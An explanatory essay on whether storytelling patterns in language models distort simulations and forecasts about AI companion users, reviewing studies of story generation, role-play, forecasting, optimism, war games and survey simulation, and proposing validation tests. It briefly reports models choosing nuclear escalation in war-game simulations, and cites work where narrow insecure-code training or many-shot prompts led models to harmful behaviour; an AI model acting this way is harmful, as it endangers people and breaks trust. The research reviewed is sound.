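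A two-sentence opening may be too short for a base model to continue coherently. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out a small base model because it did not write coherent stories. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the models at least the first 40% of a real story. Most of the 3,023 stories came from *The New Yorker*. They tested four versions of the open model OLMo 32B, the base model and one version from each of three successive post-training stages. A classifier then labeled the main emotion in each sentence of the continuations.

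| Emotion in the sentence | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors. Li and colleagues think the excess probably comes from emotional genres that are overrepresented on the web. This is what one would expect if a model absorbed the drama in its training text. Post-training then reduced the conflict so far that the finished assistant wrote less than half as much as the human authors.

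The labels describe a sentence's emotional tone, so a calm sentence about a divorce would count as neutral. The instructions also differed, since the base model got only the story while the other versions were told to continue it. Sadness and warmth changed little after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages made the stories calmer without making them happier. This explains the lack of conflict in assistants' fiction better than it explains the cheerful morals.

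The effect also varies in size. In three other model families, conflict and surprise together fell from 55–68% of sentences to 33–39%. The human figure was 41%, so those assistants' writing was only slightly calmer than people's.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that models write whatever is most common in their training text. The researchers asked four recent models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions. Half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of just 11 words. These words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara. GPT-4 had already given the name Elara to Dr. Morgan in 2023.

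The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in contemporary novels. It was rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, one of the four models. Even in that model's post-training data, fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages, where training rewards preferred answers, so a small number of examples may have had a very large effect.

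Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and so toward harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. They haven't tested this. If they are right, post-training could strongly affect robot romances, because much of that genre is fan fiction, which uses other people's characters, often in sexual stories. A model could be trained on thousands of these stories and still not write any like them.

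### Can models play selfish people?

Post-training may also affect which characters a model can play. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a test with 800 fictional characters split equally into moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. A model gets a description of the character and the scene, and is told to play the part as an expert actor.

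A second model then looks for moments that are out of character and rates each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the worst single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and has one lapse rated 3 scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 4.7. The last term makes up for the greater chance of a lapse in a longer conversation.

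Across the models, the average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put themselves first. One scene called for a scheming queen to try to charm her way into a rival's tower, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults and the rival make physical threats.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. But they tested no base models, and some of their results don't fit this explanation. Loyal characters lost about as many points as manipulative ones, although no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Claude models did poorly as villains, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest. Schemers may be harder to write than heroes. The models they tested are also about a year old or more.

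Whatever the cause, playing egoists badly could matter for simulating companionship, because ordinary selfishness is part of many relationships. A real user might hide the app from a spouse, or cancel on friends to stay home with it and lie about why. A simulator with this weakness might make the user too considerate, or have the couple fight openly when real people would say nothing.

### Does a story say anything about a forecast?

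The main objection to using any of this evidence is that a model asked for a story should write one, and a novelist can write about a robot uprising without expecting one. In the formula for mixing genres, a request for a story puts nearly all the weight on fiction. These experiments therefore show what happens in a model's fiction, but not how much weight fiction gets when a researcher asks what will happen to real people.

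The objection is largely right about the events in the stories. The blackmailer in Dr. Morgan's story, for example, is not evidence that GPT-4 expected companion app users to be blackmailed.

The crowdworkers got the same request as the models, so the request can't explain why the crowdworkers wrote about loneliness, grief and murder while the models repeatedly wrote the same hopeful plot. Those differences come from the models. If post-training caused them, they may not be limited to fiction, because post-training also shapes an assistant's other answers. The same tendency might make its probability estimates optimistic, for example.

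Many simulations also ask for something close to a story. The system that Shen and colleagues built to simulate companion users has a "scriptwriter", a "director" and a "story tree". Even a request for a biography of someone's five years with an AI companion calls for a main character, a series of events and an ending. A model that ends its fiction with a lesson could easily end the biography with one too. A request for the percentage of users who will still have their companion after five years leaves much less room for a plot, so results from fiction are a weaker guide to the answer.

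## Do story patterns carry over into simulations and forecasts?

*The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models absorb storytelling patterns from their training text and apply them to subjects that have nothing to do with fiction. People wrote most of that text, and they wrote it to hold a reader's attention. Even patients who write about their lives in therapy tend to arrange events around a main character, a conflict and a change. If the paper is right, a model that ends its robot romances with a hopeful moral might not answer soberly when a researcher asks what will happen to real people. The paper also argues that the patterns grow stronger as a conversation gets longer, which would leave a simulation of five years with an AI companion especially exposed because its transcript is very long.

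Their paper is a literature review, and most of the studies it relies on are about other subjects. In one, models that had learned to write insecure computer code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another, researchers filled a prompt with examples of forbidden behavior, and models became more likely to behave the same way as the number of examples grew. These studies show that a habit learned in one narrow task can spread to others and that a long context can change how a model behaves, but neither study's results came from exposure to stories.

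Rigby and colleagues also cite the finding by Yi and colleagues that models play villains badly, which Yi and colleagues blame on safety training. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training itself comes from human text, in which most characters are kind. This makes their theory hard to test, because good and bad performances could both count as signs of inheritance. Novels are full of convincing villains, so a model that had simply inherited the conventions of fiction should play them well.

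They concede a strong counterargument. Repeated rounds of post-training on human judgments of answers change a model so much that it is hard to trace any of the finished assistant's habits to the stories in its pretraining text. They also admit that none of the studies they reviewed isolates their proposed mechanism. To test it, they suggest scoring conversations of 20 turns or more for heroes, antagonists and underdogs. If the scores do not rise as the conversations get longer, their hypothesis is wrong.

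### Forecasts written as a script

A more direct test is to ask for the same forecast twice, once as a plain question and once as a story. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) did this with 12 models and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a candidate's approval rating would pass a certain level by a certain date. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. For both prompts, each model got the same summaries of up to 30 news articles on the question.

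The direct prompt told the model it was an expert forecaster and asked for a probability. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. Lu had reason to think this might help because, in an earlier study, GPT-4 had been good at naming Grammy winners when it wrote a scene about a family watching the ceremony.

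Lu scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives scores for five of the models on the main set of 334 questions and on 130 later ones, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened.

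| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Later set, direct | Later set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script on the main set, and 10 of 12 did worse on the later set. Scores on the main set worsened by 0.04 on average, which is most of the gap between o3 and a mid-ranked model. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored better than DeepSeek-V3 did.

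Asking for a story makes forecasts less accurate, at least for these models, which are now well over a year old. The experiment does not show that it makes them more dramatic, because Lu did not report whether the scripts predicted too many upheavals. The only detail about direction suggests that the two Claude models' scripts were too cautious, since they gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

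The loss may also come from a single instruction in the prompt, that the two experts never get things wrong. Lu had to insist on this because a model would otherwise sometimes write a scene in which the experts discuss their failed prediction and sigh about it, so that the plot replaced the forecast. But playing an infallible expert may make a model overconfident, which the Brier score penalizes heavily.

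The news summaries gave the models facts to work from, and the questions were settled after 38 days on average. Someone who asks about the fifth year of a relationship with a chatbot has no such articles to supply. A story format could do more harm with a question like that, though nobody has measured this.

### Does post-training make probabilities optimistic?

The cheerful endings that Beguš collected raised the possibility that post-training also makes a model's probability estimates too hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure this. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health and other everyday matters, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. Their score is

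skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, scoring from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with the assistants made from them. Post-training raised the score in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points. They conclude that post-training amplifies optimism in Llama and compresses the bias in Qwen. But the score moved closer to zero in only three of the five Qwen pairs. In the other two it ended up further from zero, in one case going from +0.4 to −15.5.

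A bigger problem is that the score simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. A model that gives 70% for success and 40% for failure scores +10, and so does a far more pessimistic model that gives 40% for success and 70% for failure. A very optimistic model that gives 90% for success and 10% for failure scores zero. A positive score actually indicates that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome it is asked about.

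Cho and Koshiyama notice this in one case. GPT-5.4-mini has one of the highest scores, but they attribute it to inflated ratings for both good and bad outcomes, which average about 57% and 56%. Sonnet 4.6 leans more clearly toward bad outcomes, averaging about 49% for them and 43% for good ones. Even that is hard to call an error, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows how often such people succeed.

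The benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether post-training makes models hopeful. It does show that post-training changes the probabilities models assign to uncertain events, in opposite directions for different model families. It also shows a practical danger in using models to forecast companionship. A model with a score of +10 might assign probabilities totaling 110% to a user suffering a painful break and the same user avoiding one, and a researcher who asked only about breaks wouldn't notice the inconsistency.

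When a scenario stated the true rate, such as a school accepting 25% of applicants, every model repeated it correctly. The inconsistency appeared only when the models had to estimate the rate themselves, as they would have to for long-term users of AI companions.

### War games and the literature of war

Simulated diplomacy may offer the closest parallel to the worry about companionship. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose up to three of 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and could send messages. Another model then summarized the consequences for all of them.

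The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for military posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, even when no country had attacked another, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. Of the four assistants, GPT-3.5 escalated the most in the peaceful scenario, where its average score rose from 10 to 26.

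Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models, though the study did not have people play this one. They suggest that the models may escalate because scholars of international relations mostly study how conflicts escalate and seldom study why they don't. A model trained on this literature would have read far more about crises than about uneventful periods. The argument about companionship is the same, except that it concerns novelists rather than scholars.

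The researchers did not test this explanation, and some of their results fit it poorly. GPT-4 was presumably trained on much the same literature as GPT-3.5, yet its average score in the peaceful scenario was less than half as high. The game may also have encouraged conflict, since the researchers gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order.

In the peaceful scenario, about 7% of the actions chosen by the study's one base model, an early version of GPT-4, were nuclear attacks, compared with 0.2% or less for the assistants. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The gap resembles the result for short stories, where the base model wrote far more conflict than the finished assistant. But a player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick any given one about 4% of the time, so much of the 7% could come from a model that was barely following the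 game.

Newer models still escalate conflicts in simulations. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing states through nuclear crises, and all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds that Payne's models sometimes scaled back their violence under pressure but never made a concession or withdrew. It also describes a study in which rewording the prompt, or simply rerunning the simulation, changed the decisions. In a 2024 comparison with national security experts, Lamparth and colleagues found that models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and depend heavily on the scenario.

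Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closest to testing the influence of training text. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent asked whether the associations that nuclear weapons have in Japanese writing could strengthen restraint. That is plausible, but switching languages also changes many other things, including how well a model's safety training works. Testing whether books about war make models warlike would require training a model without them, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

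### How well do simulated people match real ones?

Researchers can check simulated surveys and experiments against human results, which they can't do for a simulated nuclear war. By 2026 they had made many such comparisons, which agree fairly well about averages. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, took a survey experiment on how accurate people think a claim is, turned each person's record into a prompt, and had models give the rating instead. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects varied by model and did not consistently match the human data.

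A researcher might correctly learn from a simulation which of two app designs makes people lonelier, but should not rely on it to estimate how much lonelier.

Simulations do worse at showing how much people differ. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) uses the term variance collapse for the finding that simulated answers cluster more tightly than real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that simulations can misrepresent the variation within a population and its subgroups.

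In simulations of AI companion users, too little variation may be a more serious fault than any bias in the average, because the harms that worry people most are rare. Suppose that users' well-being after a year follows a bell curve, and that anyone more than two standard deviations below the average needs help. About 23,000 of every million real users would need help. A simulation with the right average but half the spread would put only about 30 people below the same line, so its results would look reassuringly ordinary while missing nearly everyone in trouble.

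Variance collapse and dramatization can also occur together. For example, a simulator might give every user the same moderate crisis in the third year, followed by the same recovery.

More information about each person helps only sometimes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* describes a study in which models received a two-hour interview with each participant and then predicted that person's survey answers. They were 85% as accurate as the participants were when they answered the same questions a second time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), however, concludes that richer descriptions do not make simulations faithful to individuals. The results may differ because a real interview contains things no one would have guessed, while a written profile of a "lonely engineer, 34" mostly leaves the model to fill in what it expects of lonely engineers.

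In a September 2026 report, the Pew Research Center asked whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers in opinion polls and answered "not really". The report is cited in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026).

A simulation of companionship also has to represent change over time accurately, and there is little evidence on this. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people and GPT-4o repeatedly edit machine-written article summaries to suit a certain audience, such as children. In some conditions, the system that wrote the summaries was designed to learn from their edits so that later summaries would need less work.

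With GPT-4o as the editor, both learning methods beat the ordinary system after a single round, and results then stayed flat through round 20. With people as the editors, one of the learning methods brought no significant improvement over ten rounds. The other seemed to improve, but Gröner and Chiou suspect that the participants were getting tired. Everyone in that group had started cutting sentences without rewriting anything.

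This was a half-hour task with an older model, so its results don't show what happens over years. The researchers also kept only 30 of the 64 people who finished it, mainly because the others had rushed or left the first summary unchanged. The kind of mistake is still relevant, because most people who get a companion from a researcher lose interest within weeks, while a simulated user that adapts immediately and never gets bored would keep chatting for all five years.

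### A classroom of students who confide in a chatbot

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates 20 Japanese students for 50 days. Each student has five numbers between 0 and 1, for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. Fixed rules determine who chats or quarrels with whom and how the numbers change as a result. After school, a student whose stress is high enough consults the chatbot, confides in a classmate or keeps the worry private. The probability of choosing the chatbot equals the student's dependence on AI.

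Language models are used only at that point. The student sends the chatbot one of three ready-made messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash generates a reply in one of six styles. A second call to the same model, the evaluator, takes the exchange and outputs how much each of the student's five numbers should change. Its one-sentence instruction is to act as a psychological-analysis AI and output the changes.

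The table shows the average difference after 50 days between ten classes with each style of chatbot and the same classes without one. The last column counts students who stopped coming to school, which happens when a student ends a day with zero happiness.

| Chatbot's style | Stress | Happiness | Self-reliance | Dependence on AI | Students who stopped attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms everything | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.48 | +0.51 | +3.8 |
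| Only listens | +0.21 | −0.35 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +10.5 |
| Offers solutions | −0.02 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.4 |
| Sends students back to reality | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +4.5 |
| Stirs up anger | +0.23 | −0.43 | −0.53 | +0.54 | +12.7 |
| Blames the student | +0.30 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.09 | +10.1 |

A chatbot whose worst behavior is echoing what students tell it drives half the class out of school in seven weeks. Trials with real adults over three to five weeks found changes so small that some were hard to detect. The comparison is loose, because the trial participants were adults and the six styles are deliberate caricatures, but nothing in the trials suggests harm on this scale.

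The logs show that much of the drama comes from one repeated message. Once a student's dependence reaches 0.40, every message they send the chatbot says that no one in class understands them and that they feel calmest when chatting with the AI. With the affirming chatbot, the evaluator raised dependence by about 0.42 after each such exchange. It has no access to the student's history, so it treats the tenth identical conversation as if it were the first.

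A typical student starts with a dependence of about 0.12. On average, an affirming reply to one of the other two messages adds roughly 0.27, raising it to 0.39. A second reply raises it to 0.66, and a third, now with the message about feeling calmest included, raises it to the maximum of 1. From then on, the student takes every serious worry to the chatbot. In one class that Tamai and Dan examined closely, nine of the 20 students ended with a dependence of 1 and a self-reliance of 0.

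The 0.42 includes no data on real students. It is Gemini's prediction of what happens to a teenager who tells a chatbot such a thing, multiplied by the number of conversations. In the trial by Chandra and colleagues, adults became no more dependent on their chatbot. The two results use different scales and different people, but a researcher who had only the simulation would have no hint that dependence might not increase.

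Repeating the simulation does not help with this, because it shows whether the model's judgment is consistent but gives no evidence that the judgment is right. The affirming chatbot lowered self-reliance in all ten classes, which is good evidence of consistency because it would happen by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

Some results also follow from the rules. Every alternative to the chatbot raises self-reliance, including keeping a worry private, which raises it more than confiding in a friend does. Self-reliance therefore can't fall in a class without a chatbot. Tamai and Dan point this out, and they found that removing the reward for keeping worries private changed the size of the differences in self-reliance but not their direction.

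Tamai and Dan's most revealing test changed the labels that told the evaluator what type of message each conversation contained. The original Japanese label for the message about feeling calmest means something like "dependence explosion", and the one for a quarrel with a classmate means "relationship quagmire". When Tamai and Dan replaced these labels with neutral ones, the evaluator judged that affirming replies made students happier instead of slightly unhappier. Nobody in that class stopped attending school, whereas between five and eight students did in seven runs with the original labels.

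They ran this test only once, in one class, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, it is the clearest example here of a few dramatic words leading to dramatic outcomes. Dependence on AI rose just as much with the neutral labels, so the wording explains the misery better than the dependence.

Another test reduced all the evaluator's changes to 30% of their size, because their correct size is unknown. The affirming and anger-stirring chatbots still raised dependence and lowered self-reliance. The affirming chatbot's one benefit had been lower stress, but it now raised stress, because a conversation with it relieved less stress than the talk with a friend that it replaced. An earlier version of the paper had presented that benefit as a main finding. Tamai and Dan withdrew it, along with a claim that the solution-oriented chatbot was better than no chatbot.

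They state that the numbers do not measure effects on human users, that real students stop attending school for many reasons and can come back, and that the listening chatbot's poor results cannot discredit listening, a basic counseling technique. They also note that a model may rate its own kind of writing favorably, and in this simulation Gemini evaluates Gemini.

Simulations of people who use AI companions still seem to be rare. *EmoAgent* could have the same problem, because the share of its simulated patients who got worse depends on a model's prediction of how such a patient would answer a psychological test.

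Tamai and Dan regard calibration as the most urgent next step, and suggest having people rate the same conversations as the evaluator. They add that agreement would show only that the model shares people's expectations, not what happens to users. Those shared expectations could come from fiction, since the raters will have seen many of the films reflected in the model's training data.

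## How could the bias be detected?

Comparing a simulator's forecasts with what happened to real users is a stronger test than asking people to rate the simulator's judgments. Researchers need to check whether the forecasts are skewed before checking whether the training text is the cause. Otherwise, they could spend a lot of money explaining an error that does not exist.

### Choosing a study the model has not read

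In stage one, a researcher takes a study that followed real companion users, gives the simulator each participant's answers to the first survey, and has it predict their answers to the last one. The study's results must have come out after the model's training data ends, or the model may reproduce them from that data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching human results on material in a model's training data overstates how well the model will do on anything new. It also cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, in which only one study tested predictions on new scenarios.

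Taking names and dates out of the prompt does not solve this problem. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may still infer which event the prompt describes and use what it knows. Telling the model to forget the result may not work either, but researchers can measure whether it does. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was, then, in separate conversations, revealed the outcome, told the models to set it aside and asked for a prediction again. If knowing the outcome shifts the answer, the model has failed to ignore it.

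*Living with AI Companions* came out in September 2026, so models whose training data ends before then could be asked to forecast its results. The study by Hwang and colleagues came out in October 2025, and newer models may have been trained on it. A study still in progress would be safest, because the researcher could put the forecasts in a public archive before anyone analyzes the final survey. The model's training cutoff would then not matter.

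The test should also include outcomes that hardly changed. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulator could therefore pass a test of well-established effects and still wrongly predict changes in a trial like Guingrich and Graziano's, where the Replika users and the word-game players had similar outcomes.

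### What to compare

The most obvious comparison is how often events such as ruptures occur among real and simulated participants. Researchers have to define a rupture before they see any results and ask both groups the same questions about it. If the simulator writes diaries instead, coders who don't know which diaries are real have to apply one definition to both sets.

Comparing only the averages of an outcome such as well-being can miss bias, because a model can match the real average while getting the distribution of answers wrong. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered a survey question on whether vaccines are safe. Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.05 points of the real average on a five-point scale, but it put 63% of people in a single category and only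 1% in the neutral one, which 26% of them had chosen.

Huang and Lee therefore also used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Gemini's distance was 0.38 points, compared with 0.16 for a simple statistical model that used the same six facts about each person. Most of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed compared their results with human data, but fewer than half assessed how much the simulated people varied.

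The share of people who do not change should be compared separately, because an average can hide it. If ten people in a hundred become 10 points lonelier and the rest stay the same, the average rises by one point, just as it would if everyone became one point lonelier. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) suggests that models tend toward the second pattern. Simulated participants changed their minds more often than the people they represented, but by less. Real answers also vary randomly from one survey to the next, so "no change" has to mean a change smaller than that random variation.

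### People who disappear

Simulated studies lose far fewer participants than real ones. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), five models played students with different ADHD profiles, and no more than 5% of the planned runs were missing in 39 of the 40 conditions. *Living with AI Companions*, which studied real people, lost 63% of its participants in a year.

The simulator should predict quitting a companion and dropping out of a study as separate events. *Living with AI Companions* recorded zero use for the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, so it counted quitting as an outcome. It could not record an outcome for people who never answered the second survey. The study did not ask about ruptures, but suppose 35 of the 439 people who returned (8%) had reported one. Depending on what happened to the other 743, the rate among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 3% to 66%, so a simulated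 rate of 30% could not be ruled out. The researcher could simulate only the 439 who returned, but then the result would apply only to people like them.

People's accounts of their own experience can also be shaped into a story. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes a project in which the same people were interviewed about AI in museums every year from 2023 to 2026. It warns that the repeated interviews may have led participants to present a "coherent growth story". One of the participants most resistant to AI also left the project, which may have made the group's attitudes seem to soften. Logs from a companion app would record more reliably when someone stopped using it, but they would not show whether that person minded.

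### Measuring moralization

A simulator could predict the right number of ruptures and still be biased toward stories with a moral. In cautionary tales, the heaviest users come to the worst end, so a simulator biased toward such tales should produce a stronger link between conduct and outcome than exists in real life. In the year-long study, each additional standard deviation of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. If the figure for simulated users were 0.6, the simulation would make heavy use look far more harmful than it is. A simulator biased toward uplifting stories might instead have every user who suffers a crisis recover and learn a lesson.

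High accuracy does not rule out bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but its errors biased an estimated relationship by about 30%. This happens when errors are more common for one kind of person than another.

### Scoring forecasts for individuals

A simulation can also get every group figure right but still assign the ruptures to the wrong people. To check for this, the researcher needs each person's probability of a rupture, and can get it by asking the model or by simulating the person 100 times and counting the ruptures.

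The researcher also needs a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The percentage of correct guesses is not a proper scoring rule. If 8% of users go through a rupture, a forecaster who says "no rupture" every time is right 92% of the time. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is proper. For an event with true probability p and a forecast of q, the expected score is

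p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The log score is another proper rule. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. The table shows expected scores for three forecasts when the true rate is 8%.

| Forecast | Correct yes-or-no guesses | Brier score | Log score |
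|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 0.074 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.122 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 0.080 | 0.55 |

Both proper scoring rules give the true forecast the best score, but they penalize errors differently. The Brier score penalizes the 30% forecast more than the 0.1% forecast. The log score does the reverse, because the 0.1% forecast almost rules out something that happens to one user in twelve. Researchers who worry about rare harms as well as exaggerated ones should report both scores.

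*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) applied the log score to a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. It found that adding a participant's age, gender, education, diagnosis and similar facts to the prompt barely improved predictions of that person's responses. A simulator may therefore poorly predict which companion users will have a rupture, even if it gets the overall rate right.

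A score also needs a baseline. In the study by Huang and Lee, the simple statistical model agreed with people's answers better than the language models did in four of six comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a more intuitive measure, the number of people a researcher would have to survey to predict as well as the model does. For data from a long-running American household survey, that number was about 20 for hourly wages and 600 for homeownership. If it were 20 for ruptures, a researcher could survey 20 users instead of running the simulation.

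### A worked comparison with pen friends

A simulator that exaggerates ruptures among companion users may exaggerate them in every relationship. Researchers can measure how much of the exaggeration is specific to AI by running the same test on a similar relationship between people, such as a pen-friendship. The two groups should match in age, loneliness, frequency of contact and length of the relationship, and both should communicate only in writing.

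The following numbers are invented. Each percentage comes from 200 real or simulated people.

| Relationship | Real ruptures | Simulated ruptures | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Pen friend | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Difference | | | **14 points** |

The simulator adds 8 points to the real rate for human pen friends, so about 8 of the 22 points it adds for AI companions may come from a general tendency toward drama. The other 14 points are specific to AI. The difference also appears in the ratios, since the simulator multiplies the real rate by 3.8 for AI companions and by only 1.8 for pen friends.

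Chance affects all four percentages. The variance of a percentage from n people is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances add up:

standard error = √[(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 200] = 0.051

The standard error is therefore about 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from about 4 to 24 points. The simulator probably treats AI differently, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

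Running a million simulations would cost far less than recruiting people and would make the two simulated percentages almost exact, but it would reduce the standard error only to 2.9 points. The remaining error comes from the real people, of whom 16 companion users and 20 pen friends had a rupture. Another sample of 200 could easily have included a few more or fewer. Halving the remaining error would require 800 real people in each group.

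The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of model or prompt, and another wording might give 20% instead of 30%. It doesn't account for bias in the comparison with pen friends either. People who choose a pen friend may be more patient than people who choose a chatbot, in ways that no questionnaire measured.

### Has anyone run such a test?

No published study appears to have run either stage of this test on AI companionship. The closest work is the 30-day simulation by Shen and colleagues. Three experts scored 100 simulated episodes for safety, and the automated judge's scores agreed well with their consensus (weighted kappa 0.79). This supports the judge's ratings of the companions' replies, but Shen and colleagues report no comparison between the simulated users and real ones.

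Researchers have run parts of the test on other subjects. Their results help show what each method in stage two could and could not establish.

### What would show that text is the cause?

If stage one shows a 14-point excess, the cause could be science fiction, commentary, post-training or the wording of the prompt. The table lists seven ways to narrow down the cause, from cheapest to most expensive.

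| Method | Result for the hypothesis | Result against it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | The excess shrinks when only the words for the AI change | The words make no difference | A few thousand short prompts |
| Genre cues | A story format produces more ruptures than a survey format | Every format gives the same forecast | A few thousand short prompts |
| Base against post-trained models | The base model already has the excess | Only the assistant has it | Low, but limited to open models |
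| Different training cutoffs | The excess shrinks as more first-hand accounts enter the training data | No trend, or the same trend for pen friends | Low while old models remain available |
| Searches of open corpora | Across many subjects, forecasts err in the same direction as the text | Errors are unrelated to the text | Weeks of human coding |
| Attribution | Stories and commentary about AI contribute most to a forecast of rupture | First-hand reports or ordinary human breakups contribute most | Heavy computing, plus access to the model and its data |
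| Retraining on filtered text | Removing those stories and commentary shrinks the excess for AI only | The excess survives | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, even for small models |

### Changing the words in the prompt

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one respect. One might describe a woman of 41 who has written to an AI companion every evening since March, and the other might describe the same woman writing to a pen friend. In a third version, she could write in a diary. A diary cannot leave or betray her, so if the model still writes a crisis into the third year, the partner is not the cause of the crisis.

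A researcher can describe the same product to a model as "a chatbot app", "an AI companion" and "an artificial being", and compare the model's forecasts of the rupture rate. The true rate cannot depend on what the researcher calls the product, so any difference between the forecasts must come from the words. Comparing forecasts for pen-friendships and AI companionships proves little without human data on both, because the two may turn out differently in reality.

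The main confound is that a single word can lead a model to assume facts the prompt doesn't state. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that telling a model someone is 65 may also suggest retirement, poor health and a lower income. "AI companion" may likewise make a model assume that the user is young, single and lonely. Specifying the user's age, relationship status and loneliness in every version of the prompt reduces the problem, but can't cover everything the model might assume.

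To test the effect of genre cues, a researcher can present the same facts about one person as a diary, a row of survey data and the opening of a short story, then ask the model the same question each time. The test could follow the design of *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), which gave language models 522 real people's answers to 65 survey questions, either as a list of questions and answers or as a life story that GPT-4o had written from those answers.

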